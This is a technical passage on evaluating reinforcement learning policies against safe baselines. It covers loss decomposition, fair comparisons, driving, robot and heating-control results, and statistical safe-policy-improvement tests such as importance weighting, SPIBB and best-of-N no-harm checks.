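The baseline is a model predictive controller. At every step it uses an approximate model of the patient or machine to plan several actions ahead, subject to written safety constraints, then carries out the first action and plans again. The weight on the controller's action, β, starts close to 1 in every state, so the controller almost entirely determines what is done. The program then adjusts β in each state to maximise the estimated return. In rarely visited states, β has had few updates and stays high, which limits the damage from a bad estimate there. Tian and colleagues prove that the blended action is, on average, the one that best balances closeness to the learner's action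 and closeness to the controller's, when the second is weighted β/(1 − β) times as heavily as the first, or nine times at β = 0.9.

The RL-AR experiments simulated a chemical reactor, a pole on a cart, and two versions of blood-sugar control. In the table, SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety. Failures are averages over five runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

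| Task | Failures in first 100 episodes: SAC | Failures: RL-AR | Final return: controller | Final return: SAC | Final return: RL-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar, insulin only | 19 | 0 | −4.55 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Blood sugar, insulin and glucagon | 59 | 0 | −7.60 | −7.43 | −3.60 |
| Chemical reactor | 99 | 0 | −8.78 | −1.74 | −0.10 |
| Pole on a cart | 94 | 0 | −1.54 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

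The controller alone never failed in the first 100 episodes either, so RL-AR kept its safety record and greatly improved on its returns.

RL-AR suits quantities such as doses and temperatures better than steering, because the average of two safe doses is normally safe, while two safe steering commands can cancel each other out when averaged. Its protection is also temporary. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learner reaches the optimal policy, the best β is zero, which leaves the controller with no influence. They count this as an advantage, because the controller's errors no longer hold the learner back. But the policy is optimal only with respect to the reward, so if the reward omits a harm that the controller's constraints prevent, that harm can return as β falls.

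The controller's model of the patient also has to be roughly accurate. Tian and colleagues changed two parameters of the simulated patient without updating the controller's model. RL-AR still had no failures when only one parameter was far from its assumed value. When both fell below about 40% of their assumed values, failures began, and in the worst cases all of the first 100 episodes failed. They attribute every failure to the controller, whose model was so inaccurate that its supposedly safe doses were harmful.

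## How much performance the baseline gives up

The further a baseline falls short of the best safe policy, the more performance a learner gives up by staying close to it. The cart's baseline makes 50 deliveries an hour. Suppose a cart that ignored safety could make 65. The difference of 15 deliveries has three causes, and a learner should remove only two of them.

### Where the 15 deliveries go

| Policy | Deliveries an hour | Seconds per delivery | Lost compared with the row above |
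|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with no limits | 65 | 55.4 | |
| Best safe policy | 60 | 60.0 | 5, the price of safety |
| Best safe policy the rules or data allow | 55 | 65.5 | 5, the exclusion loss |
| Baseline | 50 | 72.0 | 5, the construction loss |

Let Π be the set of all policies, Π_safe the safe ones, and Π_allowed the safe ones that the rules permit or the logs support. Write R*(·) for the highest expected return in a set and π_b for the baseline. Then

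R*(Π) − R(π_b) = [R*(Π) − R*(Π_safe)] + [R*(Π_safe) − R*(Π_allowed)] + [R*(Π_allowed) − R(π_b)].

The price of safety and the exclusion loss can't be negative, because each set lies inside the one before it. The construction loss can be negative if the baseline isn't in Π_allowed. For example, a clone that is less safe than its engineers think might make 57 deliveries an hour, with the extra two coming from occasionally cutting a corner no driver would have cut.

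Every safe policy gives up some performance compared with a policy that has no safety limits. For example, a cart without limits takes blind corners at full speed, while a safe one has to slow down. Better brakes or a mirror on the corner would reduce this loss, but better driving wouldn't.

The exclusion loss comes from safe behaviour that the baseline's makers ruled out or never recorded. Suppose 30 metres of each trip run through aisles that nobody mops, but the braking rule is written as if every floor were wet, which limits the cart to 1.46 m/s. Those 30 metres then take 20.5 seconds instead of 15, which accounts for the whole drop from 60 deliveries to 55. A cloned baseline loses performance in the same way when there is a safe shortcut that no driver ever took.

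The rest of the lost performance is construction loss, which comes from how the baseline was built. For example, a rule module might wait six seconds too long after every stop, or a clone might copy its drivers' hesitation.

A learner that obeys the same rules can recover the construction loss and reach 55 deliveries an hour. Somebody has to relax the rules to get from 55 to 60, or collect evidence about what they exclude, for instance by marking the dry aisles on the cart's map. The learner should never recover the performance given up for safety itself. If the cart starts making 62 deliveries an hour, the engineers should look for a hazard that their safety cost omits.

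The cloning method also affects how much performance a learner can recover. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) compares two ways of cloning ten human demonstrations in which a robot arm puts a toy corn cob in a pot. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the ordinary clone by 10% and that of the alternative clone, which started out no worse, by 30%.

Nobody knows the values in the top three rows of the table for a real machine. Engineers can estimate them in a simulator by training one learner without a cost limit, another with the limit, and a third with the baseline's rules enforced. Each result is only a lower bound on the performance of the best policy of its kind, because training may not find that policy.

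### Making the comparison fair

The learner and the baseline should do the same tasks. Suppose the cart's hourly deliveries vary from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 8, mostly because some order lists are harder than others. If each policy drives its own shifts, the difference between one shift of each has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. In a simulator, both can work through the same order lists with the same random seeds for the pedestrians. If their results then have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to

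√(2 × 8² × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 3.6,

and the engineers need only a tenth as many shifts for the same precision.

Training also depends on random seeds, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies. Engineers who train five learners and report the best one should also report how the other four performed.

Both policies also need the same information and limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) gives its rule-based heating controller the same measurements, range of actions and comfort band as its learners, so any difference in the results comes from how the controllers use them. If the cart's learner had a new camera and the baseline didn't, the comparison would partly measure the camera's effect.

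The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that, at a simulated intersection with medium traffic, the average delay per vehicle was 27.2 seconds with a learned controller, 41.5 with signals that respond to waiting cars by simple rules, and 50.7 with signals on a fixed timetable. The learned controller therefore cut delays by 34% compared with the responsive signals and by 46% compared with the fixed timetable. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), researchers often use the fixed timetable as the baseline, although responsive signals are the prevailing practice on real roads. The 34% figure is more useful for a city that already has responsive signals.

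Reports should give the return and the safety results side by side. In *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight vision-language models steered an agent through simulated city streets. In the most crowded setting, the agents reached their destination in 94% of runs, but did so without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation in only 0.7% of all runs. Test conditions also affect the safety results. When the simulator froze the street while the model was deciding, the success rate was about the same, but there were a twelfth as many collisions.

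Finally, the comparison should be at equal cost. The four cart policies in the first section included a hurried learner with 58 deliveries and 0.005 collisions an hour, and a reckless one with 65 deliveries and 0.1 collisions. The limit was 0.01. To bring the reckless learner's average down to the limit, the operators could let it drive one shift in ten and the baseline the other nine. They would then get

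0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.5

deliveries an hour. The reckless learner's lead over the baseline shrinks from 15 deliveries to 1.5, while the hurried learner, already within the limit, keeps its lead of 8. Nobody should actually schedule reckless shifts, but the calculation puts both learners on the same scale. If the cart must never hit anything, the limit is zero and neither learner has any lead.

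### Reward and cost in SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, report both reward and cost for a learner that never sees the safety cost. Their method, SafeQIL, has to infer what is dangerous from 40 demonstrations per task, which a person drove by keyboard. A classifier estimates φ(s), the probability that state s comes from the demonstrations, and the learner in effect receives

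φ(s) · r + (1 − φ(s)) · ln φ(s),

where r is the task reward. In a familiar state, with φ near 1, this is almost exactly r. At φ = 0.01 it is almost entirely a penalty of about 4.6. The training also pushes down the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value of a comparable demonstrated action.

The tests used four simulated tasks with obstacles or boundaries. SAC again ignores cost, and the adversarial imitator learns only to resemble the demonstrations. The results for the three trained policies are averages over three training seeds.

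| Task | Human: reward / cost | SAC: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Adversarial imitator: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 7.2 / 45 |
| Drive in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 11.9 / 34 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 0.1 / 98 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 0.8 / 88 |

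SafeQIL's cost was between 30% and 92% lower than SAC's, but the reward it lost per unit of cost avoided varied widely between tasks. It lost 32 points of reward to avoid 363 units of cost in the circle task, and 22 points to avoid only 15 units in the goal task.

The human's results help separate the causes of the lost reward. In the goal task, the human earned 11.4 at zero cost, so the best safe policy earns at least that much. SafeQIL earned 5.3 at a cost of 34, so at least six points of its lost reward were not due to safety. In the pushing task, the careful human earned more than SAC, which ignored safety. SAC was therefore far from the best policy without safety limits there, and its reward can't be used to estimate how much reward is lost to safety.

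SafeQIL is a reasonable choice if the only alternative is a learner that ignores danger. An operator whose baseline is already as safe as the human demonstrator would lose safety on all four tasks by switching to SafeQIL, and reward on three of them. SafeQIL's results also varied a lot across seeds. In the button task, the standard deviation of its cost was 73, which was larger than the average cost.

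### PlanRL against a rule-based driver

The most detailed recent comparisons come from driving simulators. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a learner in the simulator CARLA and compared it with a version of Autopilot, CARLA's hand-written driver, that had tuned parameters. Both receive the true positions of the surrounding traffic, so the comparison leaves out perception errors. The learner chooses an acceleration and a sideways offset from the route, and a conventional planner turns these into a smooth path the car can physically follow.

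The tests covered 76 routes in six towns, plus 25 routes in dense traffic in each of two towns, with three random seeds. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Test | Driver | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Red lights run per km | Times stuck per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six towns | Autopilot | 72 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 1.05 |
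| Six towns | PlanRL | 80 | 99% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Six towns | PlanRL with brake rule | 81 | 93% | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Dense traffic, town 1 | Autopilot | 81 | 92% | 0.06 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| Dense traffic, town 1 | PlanRL | 95 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Dense traffic, town 1 | PlanRL with brake rule | 95 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Dense traffic, town 2 | Autopilot | 67 | 85% | 0.91 | 2.70 | 1.79 |
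| Dense traffic, town 2 | PlanRL | 88 | 95% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Dense traffic, town 2 | PlanRL with brake rule | 90 | 91% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

PlanRL beat Autopilot by 8 to 21 points of driving score. Most of the lead seems to come from running fewer red lights and getting stuck less often. The share of routes finished without a collision or other terminal failure was only 1 to 6 points higher. In two of the three tests, PlanRL hit other vehicles slightly more often than Autopilot, though the differences are within the spread between seeds. PlanRL's advantage therefore varies by type of harm, which a single score doesn't show.

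Adding the emergency-brake rule to PlanRL cut vehicle collisions by 38% to 55%, but in the six-town test the car completed 93% of its routes instead of 99% and got stuck more than six times as often. Lim and colleagues attribute this to overly conservative braking, though some of the drop in completion may have been necessary to reduce collisions. The driving score barely changed because the reduction in collisions nearly offset the drop in completion.

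The same rule helped a weaker learner much more. Roach, an older method that controls the throttle and steering directly, successfully completed 9 to 15 percentage points more routes with the rule. An emergency rule adds less to the score of a learner that already brakes well, but it can still be worth keeping for the collisions it prevents.

### Letting a learned policy take over from cautious rules

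The rule-based planner PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it often gets stuck. Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether a learned policy could help in just those situations. They trained one by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars in a scene, and combined it with PDM-Closed:

1. PDM-Closed scores its 15 plans as usual and drives the best one.
2. If every plan scores zero, because each would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the learned policy suggests its most probable actions.
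3. The program simulates each suggestion for one second and carries out the one with the best score.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the learner drives and the rules take over when it gets into trouble.

| Test | PDM-Closed | Learned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 interactive scenes, rule-based traffic | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| 1,000 interactive scenes, mixed learned traffic | 24.6 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
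| 1,000 random scenes, rule-based traffic | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| 1,000 random scenes, mixed learned traffic | 61.1 | 59.9 | 68.5 |
| nuPlan's standard scenes | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| interPlan's rare scenes | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |

The hybrid outperformed both of its parts in all six tests. It scored twice as high as PDM-Closed in interactive scenes with rule-based traffic, but gained less than half a point in nuPlan's standard scenes. The performance that one set of rules gives up can therefore be large or negligible, depending on where the car drives. To measure this loss, engineers need to test their baseline on the mix of situations it will meet in use.

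The interPlan result is less encouraging than its score suggests, because the hybrid got only 44% of the way along the route, compared with 45% for PDM-Closed and 70% for the learned policy alone. The hybrid avoided more collisions than PDM-Closed, scoring 97.5 out of 100 for this compared with 91.3, so in those scenes adding the learned policy to the rules made the driving safer but no less timid.

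This arrangement is also risky because the learned policy takes control in exactly the states that the rules can't handle, and nobody has proved that it is safe there. It almost never caused a collision when the other cars were driven by copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher when they were driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and longer training didn't steadily reduce that rate. A one-second simulation can filter out some of its mistakes, but not a manoeuvre that goes wrong after three seconds.

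### When the baseline is the less safe policy

Most methods in the earlier sections assume that the baseline is safer than the learner. This assumption is worth checking, because cautious driving doesn't guarantee it. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with an adjustable driving style, and it collided slightly more often in its cautious setting than in its normal one. They suspect that hesitating in dense traffic causes dangerous situations.

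A rule-based baseline can also be much less safe on some routes than on others. Hu and colleagues tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that isn't much help at a roundabout. At two consecutive crossings with traffic lights, it collided in 3% of runs, the same as their best learner. On a longer route with a roundabout, crossings without lights and a motorway, it collided in 32% of runs, compared with 5% for the learner.

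RT-SAFE directly tests how much performance a clone gives up. Xu and colleagues wrote an expert program that plans a route and avoids people, using the simulator's exact data on pedestrians' positions and speeds. They recorded 105 training episodes of this expert, then trained a clone and a reinforcement learner on them. Both were built on the same small vision-language model and had to work from camera images and text. The learner used offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of actions from recordings, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. A second version of the learner also trained on 120 episodes driven by the first version.

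Each decision took three seconds, while the street scene kept changing. The tests covered 16 tasks on two new maps, with two seeds for the surroundings.

| Policy | Success | Collisions per run | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.0% | 9.2 | 17.8 | 0.6 m |
| Clone, most probable action | 34.4% | 7.2 | 13.3 | 0.9 m |
| Clone, sampled action | 87.5% | 5.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 m |
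| Learner, expert data only | 78.1% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 m |
| Learner, expert and own data | 87.5% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 m |

The better clone and the better learner both succeeded in 87.5% of runs, but the clone had 3.4 times as many collisions per 100 metres. Someone who compared only success rates would have rated them equal and might have kept the clone as the safer option.

The clone moved 2.1 metres per decision and the learner 2.9, so the clone had to make about 40% more stops to choose its next move, and pedestrians could walk into it at each one. This extra exposure explains only part of the difference in collisions, because the clone had almost three times as many as the learner while deciding and more than four times as many while moving.

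The comparison isn't entirely fair to the clone, because the winning learner had roughly twice as much data, including its own mistakes. With the expert's data alone, the learner still had far fewer collisions than the clone but finished fewer runs. The test is also small, with only 32 runs per policy. A success rate of 87.5% means 28 successes, and the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 96% even if the runs are independent.

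A policy that hits something every 15 metres is not a safe baseline, even if its demonstrator was careful. The expert could see the pedestrians' exact speeds and the clone couldn't, so the clone could not reproduce all of the expert's decisions. Offline learning improved on the clone without needing to put anyone at risk, until the second version collected its own episodes. Running those episodes on a real pavement would have required a safer fallback than this clone.

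The two versions of the clone are the clearest example of a construction loss. They share a network and differ only in how the program picks an action. At crossings with signals, the network gave waiting a slightly higher probability than walking. The version that always took the most probable action therefore sometimes waited forever, and it scored 34%. The version that sampled its actions eventually got across, and it scored 87.5%.

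### Robot arms and real buildings

Results from real machines are scarcer and vary more. *π*0.6* (2025) reports on a two-armed robot that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. The starting policy had learned largely from human demonstrations. Its developers then let the robot practise, with people stepping in to correct some of its mistakes, and retrained it on the results. For espresso and mixed laundry, the number of successful completions an hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by more than half. Successful completions an hour is a sensible measure because it reflects both speed and reliability, but it doesn't account for damage such as broken cups.

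*RL-100* (2025) reports that a robot folded a box in 41.4 seconds after reinforcement learning, compared with 65.1 seconds with an imitation policy. Learning from reward doesn't account for all of that difference, because the improved policy also used three-dimensional data instead of colour images and needed less computing time per action. To measure how much of the roughly 24-second gap is due to imitation alone, the developers would have to give the imitation policy the same inputs and the same fast action generator.

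Heating is a good case for comparing controllers at equal comfort, since any controller can save energy by letting people get cold. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports running a reinforcement learning controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The baseline followed the occupants' thermostat settings. A third controller used model predictive control, with a model that engineers had fitted to the house.

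To allow for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues fitted a straight line to daily energy use against outdoor temperature. Each degree colder added 5.25 kWh a day under the baseline and 4.14 kWh under the learner, a saving of about 21%. But the learner had also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained three times. When they used the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead, the learner's saving fell to 8%, and that of model predictive control fell from 18% to 11%. The learner therefore saved more than model predictive control on the first measure and less on the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

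More than half of the learner's apparent advantage over the baseline therefore came from a colder house. The remaining 8% (95% confidence interval 4% to 12%) is a real gain, but the learner ran two winters after the baseline, so other changes in the house could have affected the result. The team estimates that installing the learner in another house would take about six days of work, compared with nine for model predictive control.

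The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a larger gain in a building whose concrete structure stores heat and cold. Silvestri and colleagues trained a learner on a simple model of the building, then used it to cool the building for two months in summer. It improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller, a strong baseline, without using more energy.

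Training in a simulator doesn't always work well. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. They compared it with the existing rule-based controller, which also took over whenever the temperature in a storage tank left its permitted range.

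| | Rules, simulated 90 days | Learner, simulated 90 days | Rules, real 3 days | Learner, real 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation, the learner cut operating costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. In the real plant, it cost about 4% more to run than the rules and left the water much too cool. The engineers had already calibrated the simulator to within about 6% of the plant's measured energy use, but that was not enough to predict which controller would do better. The plant test was short, though, at three days, and the two controllers started with different amounts of heat in the tanks.

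The learner may also have had too few actions to choose from. To keep it stable, its designers derived its actions from the rule-based controller and allowed only two temperature settings for each heat source. Lademann and colleagues point out that this can exclude the best solution, in which case the learner also incurs part of the baseline's exclusion loss. The learner never used one of the two generators, and it kept charging and discharging the storage tank without taking advantage of changing electricity prices. It had no forecasts of prices or demand, so it could hardly have planned around them. Until a learner outperforms the rule-based controller in the plant itself, the factory loses nothing by keeping that controller.

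## Testing from logged data whether the learner beats the baseline

Running a learner in the real plant shows whether it beats the baseline, but the operators first have to approve a policy that has never run there. Often they must decide from the baseline's logs alone whether the new policy may take over.

The usual standard for this decision is called safe policy improvement. A method that turns logs into a new policy π meets it if

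P(R(π) ≥ R(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the expected return, π_b is the baseline, ζ is the loss that the operators will tolerate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger one. With ζ = 1 delivery an hour and δ = 5%, at most one use of the method in twenty may produce a policy that makes fewer than 49 deliveries an hour. A method that always returns the baseline meets this standard perfectly, so it also matters how often a method finds an improvement.

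### Estimating the return of a policy that has never run

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from episodes that another policy produced. The standard technique is importance weighting, which gives each logged episode the weight

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

For each logged trajectory, the weight w is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions divided by the probability that the baseline would. The average of w times the return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided the baseline has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. The engineers don't need a model of the warehouse, but they do need the baseline's action probabilities, which they must estimate if the logs don't include them.

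Each of the cart's trips is an episode. The baseline takes the side aisle on a random 10% of trips, and the new policy would always take it. A logged trip therefore has a weight of 10 if it went through the side aisle and 0 if it went through the main aisle. Out of 1,000 logged trips, the estimate uses about 100 and counts each of them ten times.

Jagerman and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy when the baseline's probabilities are small. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips can avoid some of this noise. If every trip has a return of 0.5, but only 90 of the 1,000 trips happen to use the side aisle, dividing by the number of trips gives 90 × 10 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.45. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 900, gives exactly 0.5. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this second estimate is biased but can have much lower variance,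 and that it still converges to the true value.

Long episodes are a more serious problem because the weights multiply. With three such junctions on a trip, the weights reach 1,000 and only one logged trip in 1,000 follows the new policy's route. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the baseline to take each recorded action in a 600-step episode, the episode's weight is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data these tests need can grow exponentially with episode length.

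### How many episodes a certificate takes

The operators need a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true return exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for any quantity with a known range b. The bound is the average over n episodes minus

b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Scale the cart's returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that years of logs have fixed the baseline's own average precisely. To certify a policy whose estimated return is 0.05 higher, the margin has to shrink to 0.05, which at 95% confidence takes

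n = b² · ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600b²

episodes. If the new policy could drive, b would be 1 and 600 trips would do, or 12 hours at 50 trips an hour. With weights of up to 10, b is 10 and the test takes 60,000 logged trips, or 1,200 hours.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because if the true gain is exactly 0.05, the estimate falls below 0.05 about half the time and the policy fails the test. By the same inequality, a 95% chance of passing takes four times as many episodes.

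Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it doesn't account for how rare the large weights are. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Jagerman and colleagues use, depends mainly on the measured variance. In the example where every return is 0.5 and a tenth of the trips have a weight of 10, it needs about 10,000 trips, compared with 60,000 for Hoeffding's inequality.

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, uses such a bound to decide whether to replace the baseline. Engineers split the logs, train a candidate on one part and test it on the other. The candidate replaces the baseline only if its lower bound is high enough. The test needs separate data because training favours policies that happen to look good on the training data. Testing many candidates causes a similar problem. If 20 policies that should fail each have an independent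 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The simplest correction is to test each of k candidates at δ/k.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) proves a guarantee for a rule of this kind, which keeps the old policy unless some candidate's lower bound is positive. The number of episodes sure to be enough grows with the square of the ratio of the weighted range to the gain, so halving the gain quadruples that number.

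Better statistics can shorten the wait only up to a limit, which Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, derives. Imagine every warehouse in which the new policy is no better than the baseline, while the baseline still chooses its actions with the recorded probabilities. Let K be the KL divergence from the distribution of the real logs to the nearest distribution that such a warehouse could produce. A test that keeps its error rate below δ in all of these warehouses needs at least

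ln(1/δ) / K

episodes on average. In one of Wang's test problems K was 0.021, so at 95% confidence the minimum is about 143 episodes. No choice of estimator changes it.

Wang's own test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets part of it on each logged episode, at odds that are fair or worse if the new policy is no improvement. The test certifies the policy once the money reaches 1/δ, or 20 units for δ = 5%. If the policy is no improvement, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Operators can therefore check the result after every episode and stop as soon as it is good enough, which would invalidate a test designed for a fixed number of episodes. On problems that require memory, the median wait for certification was 1.13 to 1.43 times the theoretical minimum.

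### Why a narrow baseline leaves little to learn from

If the baseline never takes some action, the logs contain no data on that action's reward, so a test that has to be right in every possible warehouse must assume the reward is the lowest possible. Wang proves that such a test can certify the new policy only if the policy still beats the baseline under this assumption for every unlogged action. Of 40 randomly generated problems with unlogged actions, 26 failed this condition, although the new policy was better than the baseline in 18 of those 26.

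Most rule modules are deterministic, so their logs show only one action in each state. If the new policy chooses that action, it gets the same reward as the rules, but if it chooses another, the test has to assume the lowest possible reward. Without a model or some other assumption, the new policy's guaranteed return therefore can't exceed the baseline's, however much data is logged.

The engineers can fix this by randomising among actions that the rules already classify as safe. The cart keeps its braking rule but takes the side aisle on some trips. If it does so on 2% of trips instead of 10%, the weights reach 50 and the Hoeffding calculation gives 1.5 million trips.

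Learning a model of the environment from the same logs doesn't solve this problem either. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the baseline almost never enters one region, so a model trained on its experience can be badly wrong there with little effect on the training loss. The model predicts a reward of 20 where the true rewards are negative, so the best policy according to the model goes straight to that region. The paper's remedy is to limit how much each update may change the probability of any action and then collect new data, which requires running the new policy.

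### SPIBB: copy the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid importance weights altogether. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), limits the new policy to changes that the logs can support:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the logs.
2. Estimate the rewards and the chances of each next state from the recorded frequencies.
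3. Mark every state-action pair whose count is below a threshold.
4. Give each marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
5. Give the rest of the probability in that state to whichever unmarked action has the highest estimated value.
6. Recompute the values under the new policy, and repeat step 5 until nothing changes.

In the next table, the cart has three ways to leave a junction and the threshold is 200.

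| Action | Times tried | Baseline | Estimated value | Ordinary learner | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 1,400 | 70% | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Side aisle | 500 | 25% | 1.3 | 0% | 95% |
| Loading bay | 100 | 5% | 1.9 | 100% | 5% |

The loading bay's high estimated value may be luck, because it is based on few trips. The ordinary learner always chooses the loading bay anyway. SPIBB leaves the probability of choosing it at 5% and moves the cart from the main aisle to the side aisle, where the evidence is better.

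Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB meets the safe policy improvement condition, but the guaranteed ζ is very large for realistic amounts of data. They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where no return exceeds 1. An earlier theorem that they build on would require about 8 million tries of every move in every square to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. SPIBB lets engineers choose a threshold such as 20 tries instead, but its own theorem then allows a loss of more than 100, so the case for SPIBB depends on its experiments.

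In the grid, the baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times with freshly generated logs and looked at both the average result and the worst 1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because some moves appeared only once or twice. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1%, with a slight exception for low thresholds on the smallest datasets. Ordinary learning also became safe, at 100 trajectories, when a policy that moved at random collected the logs, which shows that much of the danger had arisen because the baseline's data was so narrow.

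A variant that can also reduce the probability of a marked action has no proof of safety, but it did better in most of the tests. When the baseline was very poor and data were scarce, SPIBB was too cautious and ordinary learning did better. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version for a simulated helicopter, where states never repeat exactly. It replaces the counts with a measure of how many similar states the logs contain. On average, ordinary deep Q-learning performed worse than the helicopter's baseline, while the SPIBB version improved on it.

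### Getting more out of the same logs

Counting each state separately wastes data when many states behave alike. If a dry floor affects the cart's wheels in the same way in every aisle, a skid in aisle 3 is also evidence about aisle 7. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) lets engineers declare which state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities, and the method then pools the counts for those pairs. Before looking at any data, the method also removes actions whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of another action in the same state, since no optimal policy would take them.

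Engelen and colleagues ran each experiment with 1,024 random seeds. On some tasks, pooling or pruning cut the data needed by a factor of 100 or more compared with SPIBB. But with pooling, an unlucky estimate affects every state that shares it, and in three of the five tasks the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with plain SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in a simulated rock-paper-scissors game. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the drops stayed within the allowed loss ζ, but in a taxi simulation ζ was about 2,895, which is an easy limit to meet.

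*Policy Learning with Abstention* deals with a simpler problem, a single choice between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The method finds the policy that looks best on one part of the data, then collects all the policies that do nearly as well. Where one of these disagrees with the best-looking policy, the method abstains and the baseline decides. Abstaining also makes it easier to test whether the new policy beats the baseline, because cases where the two agree contribute nothing to the difference between them and add no noise to its estimate.

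The policy earns a bonus for abstaining, and a larger bonus makes it abstain more readily. The experiments used five bonuses, from 0 to 0.2. The method tests the resulting policies in turn on held-out data, each at a fifth of the permitted error rate, and adopts the first whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 repetitions on artificial data, it adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more samples, it found improvements more often than competing methods, but with 500 or fewer, a method that tested only the best-looking policy did better.

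### The no-harm test for best-of-N

Best-of-N, which approximates a quantilizer by drawing N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one, also needs a test against its baseline. Scores rise with N, but the quality people care about can peak and then fall. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose N from logs with one answer and one reward per question.

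They don't need to know how likely the model was to produce each answer. If an answer outscores a fraction F of fresh answers to the same question, and no two answers tie, its importance weight is

N · F^(N−1).

With N = 256, an answer that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, and one that outscores 90% has a weight of practically zero, so nearly all the logged answers have almost no effect on the estimate. The 3,973 questions in the main test had an effective sample size of only about 25 at N = 256.

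The no-harm test computes lower bounds on the improvement for all candidate values of N together and chooses the N with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it falls back to N = 1, which is the model on its own. Schweisthal and colleagues tried it on school mathematics questions with a small Qwen model and a poor scoring model. N = 1 was the best choice for that combination. The "doubly robust" estimate in the table predicts each reward with a model and corrects the prediction with the weighted logs.

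| Estimate | Harmful choices, highest estimate | Harmful choices, highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 77% | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 73% | 14% |

The doubly robust test did not meet its 5% error target. Its guarantee holds only as the logs grow without limit, and at N = 256 its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time.

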